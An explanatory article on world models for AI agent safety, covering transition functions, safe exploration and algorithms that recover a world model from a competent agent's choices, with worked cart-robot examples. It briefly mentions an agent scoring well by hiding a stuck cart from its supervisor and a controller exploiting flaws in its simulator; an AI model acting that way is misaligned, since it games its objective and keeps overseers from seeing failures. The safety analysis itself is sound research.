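# Learned world models for AI agent safety: recovering them, checking them and using them

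## What a world model is and why agent safety might need one

A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment will respond to an agent's possible actions. An agent is a system, such as a warehouse robot, a chess program or flight-booking software, that chooses actions to achieve goals. Given the current situation and a possible action, a world model returns the situations that could come next, with a probability for each. The agent, or a person supervising it, can then examine the likely consequences of an action before the agent takes it.

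The term has looser uses too. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li counts it among the "most overloaded terms in AI today". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Researchers apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and a neural network's internal representation of the present state. The AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that a world model lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". Most safety proposals rely on this meaning, which is close to the one used in reinforcement learning.

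### The reinforcement-learning setting

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour by acting and receiving feedback. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) starts from three concepts. A state is a set of variables that describes the environment at one moment. An action is something the agent can do to change the state. The dynamics determine how the state changes, given the current state and action.

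For example, a robot might push a loaded cart toward a doorway. The state includes the cart's position, speed and load, and where people are standing. The actions include pushing, pulling back and waiting. If the robot pushes when the cart is in front of the doorway and someone is beside the cart, it goes through with probability 0.699, sticks against the frame with probability 0.3, and tips onto someone with probability 0.001.

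Those numbers are one row of the transition function, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ for every state s and action a. This notation assumes the Markov property, which means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Control engineers usually write the dynamics as a fixed function plus a disturbance, but the probabilistic form is more natural for the cart because tipping over is not a small deviation from going through.

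The standard framework, called a Markov decision process, uses two more terms. A policy is the rule, learned or written, that the agent uses to pick its actions. A reward is a number that scores each step. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Without the reward and the discounting of later rewards, the model is a controlled Markov process, which consists of states, actions and the transition function. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses this setting and gives the agent goals instead of rewards, for example "the cart must eventually be through the doorway". Separating the transition function from the goal or reward is useful for safety because the transition function describes what the robot's actions do, while a goal or reward expresses what somebody wants. The same 0.001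 probability matters whether the robot's job is to deliver quickly or to keep the corridor clear.

In these terms, a world model is a learned approximation of the transition function. Richens and colleagues require its error to stay below some bound ε for every transition. Even with a small ε, a model can miss a rare but dangerous outcome. For example, a model that gives the cart's outcomes probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 is never wrong by more than 0.001, but it assigns zero probability to the only outcome that injures anyone.

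### Agents with and without a model

A model-free agent learns its policy directly from experience, or learns a value for each action and picks the highest. The value of action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, V(s′) is the expected total reward from the next state onwards, and the sum runs over all next states. Suppose the designer scores a cart through the door as 1, a stuck cart as 0 and a cart on top of someone as −1,000. If we ignore the immediate reward and the discount, pushing is worth 0.699 + 0 − 1 = −0.301, and the robot should do something else. If the injury is scored as −500 instead, pushing is worth +0.199, and the robot pushes.

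A model-free robot that has learned this value holds one number, −0.301. Endless combinations of probabilities would give the same number, so nobody can read the risk of tipping off it. If the designer revises the penalty, the number is out of date and the robot needs new experience to correct it. A model-based agent keeps an estimate of the probabilities and redoes the sum. (With the faulty 0.7, 0.3, 0 model it would get +0.7 and push, whatever the penalty.)

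The model can also predict more than one push ahead. A rollout is a simulated sequence of states and actions. It starts from the current state, and each step picks an action and draws the next state from the model's probabilities. The number of steps is the horizon, H. Small risks add up over a long horizon. If the robot repeats the push at the same doorway 100 times, the chance of at least one tip is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Over 1,000 pushes, it is about 63%.

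Model-predictive control uses rollouts to choose actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the cycle, which for the cart would go as follows.

1. List some candidate action sequences of length H: push now; pull back, straighten and push; wait for the person to move, then push.
2. Simulate each sequence many times in the world model and score the results.
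3. Execute only the first action of the best sequence, here "wait".
4. Observe what actually happened, and plan again from there.

Replanning at every step limits the damage from a bad prediction, because the robot never commits to a long plan based on it. It does not help when the prediction for the next step is wrong, which is when the tip happens.

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of a world model. An agent can use the model to plan. A developer can train a policy on the model's rollouts, and the policy may then run without the model but keep any biases it learned from those rollouts. An evaluator can use the model to test and rank policies without letting the model issue any actions.

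The distinction between model-based and model-free agents is old and not very sharp. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy of it. Richens and colleagues concede that the later success of model-free agents largely supported this view, but they also cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit world models.

On the model-based side, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave the name much of its present currency. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a shooting game, trained a neural network to predict what came next, and then trained a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions. Back in the real game the controller survived about 1,100 time steps on average, where 750 counts as solving the task. (When they made the simulation less random, the controller learned to exploit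 its mistakes and did worse than chance in the real game.)

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in three board games without being given the rules. MuZero's model predicts only the reward, the value and the likely next move, because planning needs nothing else. Its internal states need not correspond to anything in the environment. Wang and colleagues note that a model of this type can omit safety-relevant facts that the task does not require, which could include the presence of a person beside a doorway.

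Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined rollouts, applied the method to larger environments. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data, and it learned by practising in the game. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) collected diamonds with Dreamer 4, which they trained only on recorded play. They chose this approach partly because it is often unsafe for a half-trained robot to practise in the physical world.

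### Safe exploration

The direct way to learn the cart's probabilities is to push carts and count the outcomes. This works for the first two outcomes. A few hundred pushes are enough to estimate the 0.699 chance of getting through to within a few percentage points, and a stuck cart wastes only a little time.

Counting works poorly for the third outcome, because the robot hits a person only once per 1,000 pushes on average. After 1,000 pushes there is a 37% chance that it has hit nobody, in which case it would estimate the risk as zero. To estimate the risk to within about 10%, it would need roughly 100,000 pushes and would hit about 100 people, which no hospital or warehouse would accept.

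This is a case of the safe exploration problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) defines exploration as taking actions that seem suboptimal given current information but teach the agent about its environment. In a video game, the worst result of a bad action is a lost score. Elsewhere, a bad action can destroy the agent, trap it in a state it cannot leave, or damage property. Common exploration rules don't account for these dangers. Some choose actions at random, and others treat anything untried as promising.

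*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) points out that even with a well-chosen reward, an agent that learns by trial and error has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. A penalty of −1,000 for tipping a cart, for example, has no effect on the agent's learning until it tips the cart for the first time. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that DQN, a standard model-free agent for video games, makes on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes, such as jumping off a cliff, while training in simulation.

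One partial remedy is to hard-code an override, so that a robot helicopter, for example, climbs whenever it gets too close to the ground. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says this works when designers know the few things that can go wrong, but probably not for an agent running a power grid. Another is to have a person approve risky actions, though an exploring agent may take too many, too fast, for that person to review. The 2018 review describes a third, a detector trained on examples from a human that overrides actions it classes as too dangerous. It prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones.

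With a world model, the robot could do much of its exploring in rollouts, where a million pushes would produce about 1,000 tips and injure nobody. The robot could also use the model to check each real action before taking it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests extrapolating forward to see whether an action would leave the region known to be safe, or whether a trusted policy could still recover from it.

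All of this assumes that the model already contains the 0.001. A simulator can repeat a known risk many times, but it cannot reveal one that its makers left out. If the robot could learn the number only from its own trials, it would need to have the accidents the model is meant to prevent. The number has to come from another source, perhaps physics, accident records across many robots, or an agent that already behaves as if it knew the risk. Failing that, the model should at least represent its uncertainty. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) extends its theoretical case for safe exploration to agents that learn a world model, provided the true values always lie within the model's stated uncertainty. For the cart, the error bar would have to include 0.001 before the first accident.

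### What safety researchers would do with a model

Exploration is one item on a longer list. Richens and colleagues name several groups of safety proposals that require an accurate predictive model of the agent and its environment. Applied to the cart, they come to this:

- Verifying plans: a checker works out where a proposed route leads and rejects it if the chance of injury is too high.
- Exploring safely: the robot tries new ways through the doorway only where the model predicts that it can recover from a mistake.
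- Predicting human responses: the model covers people as well as objects, including whether the person by the door will step aside and how a supervisor would judge the result.
- Avoiding bad incentives: designers look for ways in which the robot could score well by doing something nobody wanted, such as keeping the supervisor from seeing a stuck cart, and change its objective accordingly.
- Defining harm or deception: both ideas involve a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so a robot needs some model of the alternatives before it can take them into account.

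A further group of proposals would do without agents and keep only a passive predictor that answers questions.

These proposals require different things from a world model, so a model good enough for one may be useless for another. Verifying a plan requires trustworthy probabilities for rare physical events, while predicting human responses requires a model of people, which more data about doorways won't provide.

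All of these safety methods also depend on an accurate world model, which may be unavailable once an agent is capable enough to need them. Richens and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that the capabilities of model-free agents will outpace our ability to learn accurate models of complex environments. AI systems already solve prediction problems in domains that people cannot yet model. Suppose a robot has learned from millions of deliveries and handles doorways better than any simulator its makers have. Its supervisors would understand the situation less well than the robot does and would have nothing to check its plans against.

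One way to get that input is to infer the model from the agent's own choices, which gives a recovered model. Richens and colleagues proved that this is possible in principle for any agent that is competent enough at multi-step goals, but they left scalable algorithms and the use of the models for safety to future work. The other way is to fit a model to recorded experience of the environment, which gives a trained model, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's game or Dreamer 4.

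The 0.001 probability is hard to get right by either route. An imperfect agent may not have learned the rarest transitions, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, so its choices may not reveal them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that safety-critical failures may also never appear in a fixed training set. Developers therefore need to check a model's accuracy, especially on rare and dangerous outcomes, before using it to collect human judgments of simulated behaviour, test and train agents, screen proposed actions, or put a limit on harm.

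## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Suppose a robot is good at moving carts through doorways, but nobody can inspect what it has learned. A supervisor can still offer it a choice between two goals for ten pushes of a cart: getting it stuck at most twice, or getting it stuck more than twice. A competent robot will pick the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its choice reveals something about how often carts stick. Richens and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm and proved that the choices of a sufficiently competent agent determine every transition probability in its environment, up to an error that shrinks as the agent gets better at long tasks.

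### Goals and competence

A goal in this setting consists of some acceptable states (or combinations of state and action) and a requirement that the agent reach one of them now, at the next step, or eventually. An example is "The cart must eventually be through the doorway." Richens and colleagues write such goals in linear temporal logic, a standard notation for stating what must happen over time.

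A sequential goal is a list of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, for example "bring the cart to the doorway, push it, and have it through at the next step". The number of sub-goals is the goal depth, n. If the cart must be through at the next step and it sticks, the whole attempt fails. Without this rule, the agent could retry until it succeeded, and the probability that a single push works would hardly matter.

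An either-or goal combines several sequential goals, any one of which is enough for the agent to succeed. Its depth is that of the longest sequential goal. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, by a fixed series of steps that all have to work, or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on each step's odds of success, so the robot's choice gives information about those odds.

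The agent's competence has to hold across many goals. A bounded goal-conditioned agent is a policy π that satisfies, for every goal ψ of depth up to n and every starting state,

P(π achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the best chance any policy has of achieving ψ)

Here δ is the failure rate. If the best possible policy achieves a goal half the time and δ is 0.04, the agent must achieve it at least 48% of the time. The definition does not depend on how the agent was built or trained, or on whether its preferences satisfy the axioms of rational choice.

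The theorem also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the whole state, and its policy must be deterministic, meaning that the same history and goal always lead to the same action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes these last two conditions.

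That last assumption is a problem for safety because it rules out irreversible accidents, the ones a supervisor would most like to know about. The proof requires the robot to return to the doorway after every push, including pushes that tip the cart onto someone. If an accident wrecks the robot or kills the person, nothing can restore the original state, and the theorem no longer applies.

### Finding the count at which the choice switches

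To measure how often a push leaves the cart stuck, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Pick the transition to measure (push, then stuck) and a second action, such as waiting, to serve as a signal.
2. Fix a number of trials, say ten. In each trial the robot brings the cart to the same position at the doorway and pushes.
3. Set a count k, starting at zero, and give the robot an either-or goal: push now and then get stuck at most k times in the ten trials, or wait now and then get stuck more than k times.
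4. Look at the robot's first action. If it pushes, it has chosen "at most k". If it waits, it has chosen "more than k".
5. Raise k by one and ask again, until the robot first chooses "at most k". Call this count k*.
6. Estimate the probability as (k* − ½)/10.

The algorithm takes only the policy as input, and step 4 needs only the first action that the policy would output for a given state and goal. A supervisor could therefore query the policy about ten thousand cart pushes without the risk of carrying any of them out.

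The count k* estimates the probability because the robot has no influence over the result of a push. All it can do after its first action is bring the cart back and push again. So its best chance of staying at or below k is the chance that a binomial random variable X, with N trials and success probability P, comes out at k or less:

P(X ≤ k) = Σ (N choose r) Pʳ (1 − P)ᴺ⁻ʳ, summed over r from 0 to k

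For the cart, P is 0.3 and N is 10.

| k | Chance of at most k sticks | Chance of more than k sticks | Choice of a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | more than 0 |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | more than 1 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | more than 2 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | at most 3 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | at most 4 |

A perfect agent switches at k = 3, which is the median number of sticks in ten pushes. The median of a binomial variable is within one of its mean, NP, so dividing the median by N gives a value within 1/N of P. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from k before dividing, so it returns 2.5/10, or 0.25. With 50 pushes, the agent switches at k = 15 and the estimate is 14.5/50, or 0.29.

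An agent with a failure rate of δ can pick the worse option, but only if that option's chance is at least (1 − δ) times the other's. A failure rate of 0.04 changes nothing in the table, because no row has two options that close. At a failure rate of 0.5, the agent could switch at 2, 3 or 4, giving an estimate of 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35.

Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition function. This takes a manageable number of questions, since a binary search over k finds the switch among 50 pushes in about six. Writing the questions down is harder, because a goal that is short in English, such as "at most 15 of 50", must be written formally as a list of every order in which the sticks could occur, and 50 pushes have more than 10¹⁵ possible orders.

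Richens and colleagues therefore also give a simpler algorithm, with weaker error bounds, that compares only two streaks at a time. It first checks whether a push is more likely than not to stick. If not, it fixes a streak of, say, ten clear pushes and compares it with one stick, two sticks in a row, and so on. Ten clear pushes have a chance of 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028, while two sticks have a chance of 0.09 and three have 0.027, so a perfect agent switches to the ten clear pushes when the alternative reaches three sticks. The algorithm then takes the midpoint between two and three and solves P²·⁵ = (1 − P)¹⁰, where P is the chance that a push sticks, which gives about 0.28.

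### The error bound and rare accidents

Theorem 1 states that the recovered probability P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The n in this formula is the goal depth. Each push uses two sub-goals (get the cart to the doorway and push, then observe the outcome) and the signal at the start uses one more, so N pushes need a depth of 2N + 1. When the failure rate is small and the number of trials is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n + 1/n.

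Suppose the robot has a failure rate of 0.04 on goals up to depth 50, or about 24 pushes. For a stuck cart, with P = 0.3, the error bound is about 0.094, so the recovered value lies roughly between 0.2 and 0.4, which is accurate enough for planning deliveries.

If a cart tips onto someone with probability P = 0.001, the bound on the estimate's error is about 0.0065. This is much tighter in absolute terms, but it is over six times P, so the estimate could be zero or about seven times the true value. To reduce the bound to half of P, the robot would have to be just as competent at goals of depth 8,326, which means more than 4,000 pushes in a row.

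The switching rule explains why the algorithm can miss rare tips. Over 100 pushes, the chance of no tips is about 90%, so a perfect agent asked to choose between "no tips" and "at least one tip" picks "no tips". It makes the same choice for any number of pushes up to 692, because a run without tips is still more likely than not. A robot in a world where carts never tip would make the same choices, so the algorithm returns a tipping probability of zero in both cases. Richens and colleagues call this a sparsity bias.

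To get the tipping probability to within 10%, the bound requires a depth of about 208,000, or 104,000 pushes. The robot that counted its own accidents in the previous section needed roughly the same number. Both methods face the same binomial spread, so asking an agent about its choices does not remove the statistical difficulty of estimating rare events. It does avoid repeating the accidents, but the robot must already have learned about them well enough to distinguish between two bets on the outcome of a hundred thousand pushes.

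Few real agents are likely to come near this. If a robot loses a little of its chance of success at each sub-goal, the losses compound. To stay within a 4% failure rate over 8,326 sub-goals, it could lose no more than about five parts in a million at each one. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for agents that react only to the current state and goal. For any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent of this kind will exceed that rate on some deep enough goal.

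By Lu and colleagues' result, an imperfect agent of this type can't maintain any fixed failure rate as n grows. This undercuts Richens and colleagues' remark in the original paper that a high failure rate hardly matters in the formula. Their arithmetic is right that an agent with δ = 0.9 has a bound only about three times as wide as one with δ = 0.04, and that a large enough n makes up the difference, but it requires δ to stay fixed as n increases. The problem affects the algorithm less than the definition, because recovering one transition requires competence only at the n or so goals that the algorithm tests. Lu and colleagues build on this by certifying transitions one at a time.

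Accidents pose a further difficulty. To measure the tipping probability, the supervisor has to offer the robot a goal such as "tip the cart onto someone more than four times", and the robot has to pursue it whenever it is the more likely option. A robot that refuses to injure people would always choose "at most k tips", so the algorithm would report a tipping probability of zero, however likely the cart is to tip. Theorem 1 doesn't cover such a robot, because the robot deliberately fails at some of the goals in the definition.

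### The 20-state experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the simpler algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Taking an action in a given state had at most five possible outcomes, so that reaching a particular state took some skill. The agents learned from recordings of random actions, each 500 to 10,000 steps long. For each length, the researchers trained ten agents on different recordings and averaged the results.

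The agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its recording and used those estimates to work out the best action for any goal. The algorithm had no access to the estimates and could only give an agent goals and observe its first action for each. The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities.

| Depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
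|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At most five outcomes are possible, so their average probability is at least 0.2 and an error of 0.031 is fairly small. Increasing the depth from 50 to 600 barely helps, presumably because the algorithm has recovered nearly everything the agent learned by depth 50. Ten thousand random steps give about 100 visits to each combination of state and action, and estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes over 100 visits would give an average error of about 0.03. The recovered model thus seems about as good as one the researchers could have fitted to the recording themselves. Recovery is more useful when the recording is gone or when the agent learned from something its supervisors never had.

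The experiment also tested agents that violate the theorem's main assumption. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1, which puts a zero in the bound's denominator and leaves no guarantee. Richens and colleagues could still recover world models from these agents. The mean error fell roughly as n to the power −1/2, the same scaling as in the theorem, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04.

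This is encouraging for real agents, which will always fail at something, but the evidence is an average over one small type of environment. The average error can be low even if a few transitions are badly wrong, and those may be the ones that matter for safety. The experiment is also weak evidence about agents without an explicit model, because the researchers had given the agent the model that the algorithm recovered.

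### Agents that look only one step ahead

The bound is useless at a goal depth of 1, and Richens and colleagues show in Theorem 2 that this is not a weakness of their proof. The theorem concerns myopic agents, which pursue only goals of the form "the next state must be one of these". Even if a myopic agent is optimal for all such goals, its choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for each transition probability.

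The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same consequences. For example, pushing and waiting leave the cart stuck with the same probability. Every action is then optimal for every one-step goal, so any pattern of choices is consistent with any value of that probability, and an observer who sees only the choices cannot rule this environment out.

A myopic agent's choices support comparisons between actions. If the robot pushes when its goal is to have the cart through at the next step, then pushing must be at least as likely to work as waiting. But the robot would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.699 and 0.1 or 0.02 and 0.01. Goals over repeated trials make it possible to estimate the probability itself, because the agent must choose between two outcomes of the same transition, the cart sticking many times or only a few. Even a single trial, at depth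 3, shows whether the probability is above or below one half.

The number of goals matters as well as their depth. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) measures how much an optimal policy for a single reward reveals about an environment with n states and m actions. If every possible environment is equally likely beforehand, the policy reveals n log m bits for any reward that varies between states. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, which is enough to specify the best action in each state but not hundreds of separate probabilities to any useful precision.

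Planning works out a policy from a model of the environment and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning works out an agent's reward or goal from its policy and a model of the environment. Richens and colleagues address the remaining case, working out the environment from the policy and the goal. Fully determining an environment requires the agent's behaviour under several goals, just as fully determining a reward through inverse reinforcement learning requires its optimal behaviour in several environments.

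To recover the probabilities, the supervisor must know which goal the agent is pursuing when it chooses. If the robot prefers to wait whenever people are nearby, without the supervisor knowing, its first action no longer indicates "more than k", and the recovered probabilities will be wrong. If both the goal and the environment are unknown, many combinations of the two may fit the same behaviour.

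### Is there a model-free path to general agents?

Richens and colleagues conclude from Theorem 1 that there is no model-free path to general agents. Their conference poster, *General agents need world models*, extends the claim to AGI. They argue that because an agent must learn a world model anyway, developers lose a main reason for avoiding explicit ones. In their view, developers might as well work on the model directly and use it to improve planning and safety.

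Rodney Brooks takes the opposing view. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he says that the world is its own best model, that it is always up to date and contains every detail, and that "the trick is to sense it appropriately and often enough." He backed this up with robots. One, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away and stopped if something was right in front of it. Further control layers made it wander and head for distant places. Two toy cars, Tom and Jerry, chased moving objects without hitting them, and their whole control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates.

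The theorem concerns agents that take arbitrary goals of some depth and do nearly as well as possible at them. These robots are not counterexamples, because they were not agents of that kind. Allen did a few fixed behaviours well, but nobody could give it an either-or goal about the next 50 pushes.

Brooks's advice runs into a problem for agents of that kind. The agent in the theorem senses everything at every step, but it has to commit itself at the first step, before any trial has taken place. The robot can sense where the cart is and who is standing beside it, but not whether the cart will stick 15 or 25 times in the next 50 pushes. That information is not in the present state of the world, so the robot must already have it.

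But Brooks's approach still works if the robot can push a cart a few dozen times before committing to a choice, because it can then observe the frequency directly. Richens and colleagues expect that an agent that can't learn a good model in advance will have to learn online, only as fast as it can interact with its environment. So an agent can do without an advance model where trial and error does little harm. That isn't true of the tipping cart, and a robot that has to get it right the first time needs the kind of knowledge that the theorem describes.

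The slogan is also easy to misread, because "model-free" usually describes a training method. Theorem 1 implies that if a model-free method succeeds in training a general agent, the resulting policy will contain enough information to reconstruct a model. It does not rule out such training. Whether developers should build the model explicitly is a separate question of cost and convenience.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on this than the 20-state experiment, because it recovers models from agents that had learned only values. This can work when an agent has learned values for several goals. In the cart example, the risk of tipping could not be recovered from the single value of −0.301 for pushing. Suppose the robot has instead learned a separate value for each of three goals, which score 1 point if the cart goes through,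 sticks or tips, respectively. If only the next state counts, its values for pushing are 0.699, 0.3 and 0.001, which are the probabilities of those outcomes in its transition function.

In general, the value of an action for any goal is a sum over the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities. Each additional goal gives another equation with the same unknown probabilities. Letcher and colleagues' method, P-learning, starts with a guessed model and adjusts it until the equations for all the goals hold as nearly as possible. It requires access to the agent's values and rewards, which is more than an algorithm that uses only the agent's choices needs.

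A few goals were often sufficient to recover an accurate world model. In FourRooms, a small maze, near-perfect recovery took one goal when moves were deterministic, four with random wind and 20 with random teleporting. In Reacher, a simulated arm that moves continuously, four goals gave an accurate model. The better an agent performed, the more accurate its recovered model was, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Model-free training therefore seems to produce world models, which supports the theorem and weakens the case that developers must build them in.

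Recovering a model from an agent does not show that the agent plans with it. An enormous lookup table with the right first action for every goal would satisfy Richens and colleagues' definition of an agent. The algorithm uses only the agent's choices, so it would recover the same probabilities from the table as from an agent that made the same choices by simulating the future. An agent can also hold information it has had no occasion to use. Letcher and colleagues trained Reacher agents only to reach positions, then recovered a model from them. New policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal at reaching given speeds.

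The claim of "no capability without understanding" in the lay summary of *General agents need world models* is stronger than what the paper proves. In the paper, Richens and colleagues decline to make deeper claims about what the agent knows. Their algorithm estimates how the environment actually behaves. Recovering what the agent believes requires assuming instead that its choices are nearly optimal according to its own model.

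The recovered model also doesn't show what causes what within a single step. Suppose a cart's wheel catches on the door frame and its load shifts, always in the same step. The transition function gives the probability that both happen, but not whether the catch shifts the load or the shifting load jams the wheel. A robot that only has to achieve goals in this doorway never needs to know which, but someone who wants to prevent the accident by strapping down the load does. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent must learn such causal relations if it can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment. Achieving many goals in one unchanging environment requires less, so the choices of an agent that can only do that may not reveal whether the strap would help.

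## Recovering models when agents see little, act randomly or face large worlds

Few real agents meet the conditions of Richens and colleagues' recovery theorem. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, a warehouse robot can't see what is behind a door, and nobody can list every state of a city street. Several papers from 2026 relax these conditions. Randomness is a fairly mild problem, but hidden states and large worlds are much harder to handle.

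### Agents that act at random

The original proof treats the agent's first action as a firm choice between two goals, but an agent that acts randomly can choose between them at random. For example, it might choose "at most 15 of 50 pushes stick" with probability 0.6 and "more than 15" with probability 0.4.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Santiago Cifuentes deals with this by comparing the two probabilities. The supervisor finds the largest k at which the agent is still at least as likely to choose "more than k", and divides it by the number of pushes, N. If the failure rate δ is below one half, the error is at most

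√(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

For a cart that sticks with probability 0.3, the bound with 50 pushes and a failure rate of 0.04 is 0.108, compared with 0.066 for a deterministic agent. At a failure rate of 0.4, the two bounds are 0.167 and 0.084. As the failure rate approaches one half, L grows without limit and the bound becomes useless.

This is because an agent can choose between "at most k" and "more than k" by tossing a coin. The chances of the two outcomes add up to 1, so the coin toss succeeds half the time, which is always at least half the best possible chance. An agent that knows nothing about carts can therefore keep its failure rate on these questions at or below 0.5. A deterministic agent cannot do this, because it has to commit to one option each time.

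*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also allows random policies, and requires competence only on average over the questions. The supervisor asks about every k from 0 to N, adds up the agent's probabilities of choosing "more than k", subtracts ½ and divides by N. Suppose that for ten pushes these probabilities are 1, 0.95, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 for k from 0 to 4, and zero for every larger k. They add up to 3.15, so the estimate is (3.15 − 0.5)/10 = 0.265.

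This helps explain why recovery worked in the 20-state experiment even though every agent failed completely at some goals. But Nayebi's error bound includes a term that is at least as large as the average failure rate at any goal depth, so deeper goals can't make up for a fixed rate of mistakes. The bound also covers only the average error, so a few transitions could still be badly wrong.

### Goals with only two alternatives

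The original algorithm also requires the agent to be competent at some unwieldy goals, since "at most 15 of 50" is shorthand for a huge list of possible sequences. Cifuentes proves that a deterministic agent needs to be competent only at goals with two alternatives, each a single sequence. The questions compare streaks, as in Richens and colleagues' simpler algorithm. If the agent is perfect, lengthening the streak from ten clear pushes to 50 changes the estimated chance of a stuck cart from 0.28 to 0.297.

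For a fixed failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, where n is the goal depth, while the general bound in the original theorem shrinks only as 1/√n. The simpler questions therefore have the better guarantee, although Richens and colleagues described their streak algorithm as the one with weaker bounds.

I would not expect real agents to satisfy the condition, though.

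The chance of 50 clear pushes in a row is about one in 55 million, so nobody could check by trial that a robot achieves this goal nearly as often as possible, and the robot is unlikely to have practised it. Streaks are also worse than counting for detecting rare accidents. If a cart tips with probability 0.001, a perfect agent prefers "one tip" to a streak of clear pushes only when the streak is longer than about 6,900. Counting detects the same risk at 693 pushes.

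### Agents that can't see the whole state

Under partial observability, the agent observes only part of the state. A robot with a bump sensor and no camera, for example, can't tell a door frame from a person's leg. Richens and colleagues left this case open.

Cifuentes proves that the bound for random agents still holds even if every state produces the same observation. This is possible because the goals refer to the true state, whether or not the agent can see it, and have no deadline. A robot that sees nothing can move at random and will eventually push a cart at the doorway 50 times. The chance that the cart sticks at most 15 times is the same binomial probability as before. The robot needs skill only for its first action, when it bets on the likelier result. To bet well, it has to know how often carts stick.

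The robot can win this bet without ever finding out that it has won, so someone who sees the true state has to judge whether it has. The robot must also have learned the probability from something other than its own sensors. A deadline or a penalty for slowness could also make the result fail, because moving at random might no longer be the best strategy.

The answer is different if the goals refer to observations. When all states look alike, every policy produces the same observations, so every policy is optimal and a supervisor can learn nothing about the transition function from the agent's choices. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions a supervisor could recover in less extreme cases. Those cases probably matter most in practice, since developers often have to train and grade agents on what somebody can observe.

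Nayebi recovers predictions about observations instead of hidden states. The supervisor picks a sequence of actions and a possible result, such as "push three times, and the bump sensor fires at least once", and the agent bets for or against it. A plain bet shows only whether the probability is above one half. To find the probability itself, the supervisor offers the agent a choice between betting on the result and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and varies that chance.

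With K evenly spaced lotteries, the mean squared error is at most 1/(4K²) plus twice the average failure rate. For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05. With the same ten lotteries and an average failure rate of 0.04, the bound rises to about 0.29, which is hardly useful for safety.

Lotteries could still help with rare accidents. The original algorithm needs thousands of pushes because it can compare a push only with more pushes. A lottery has known odds to compare a push with, so one push is enough. If a deterministic robot's failure rate is at most 0.04 on every such bet, it has to switch between the accident and the lottery at odds within about 4% of the true risk, even when that risk is 0.001. The difficulty shifts to the robot, which must know the risk that precisely and be willing to bet on an injury.

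### Memory and resets

When the state is partly hidden, an agent's predictions depend on what it remembers. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that works in several environments without being told which one it is in. Suppose two buildings have doorways that look identical, but one doorway has a raised sill, so a robot must pull carts through it instead of pushing them. A robot that does nearly as well as possible in both buildings must have different memories in each when it reaches the doorway.

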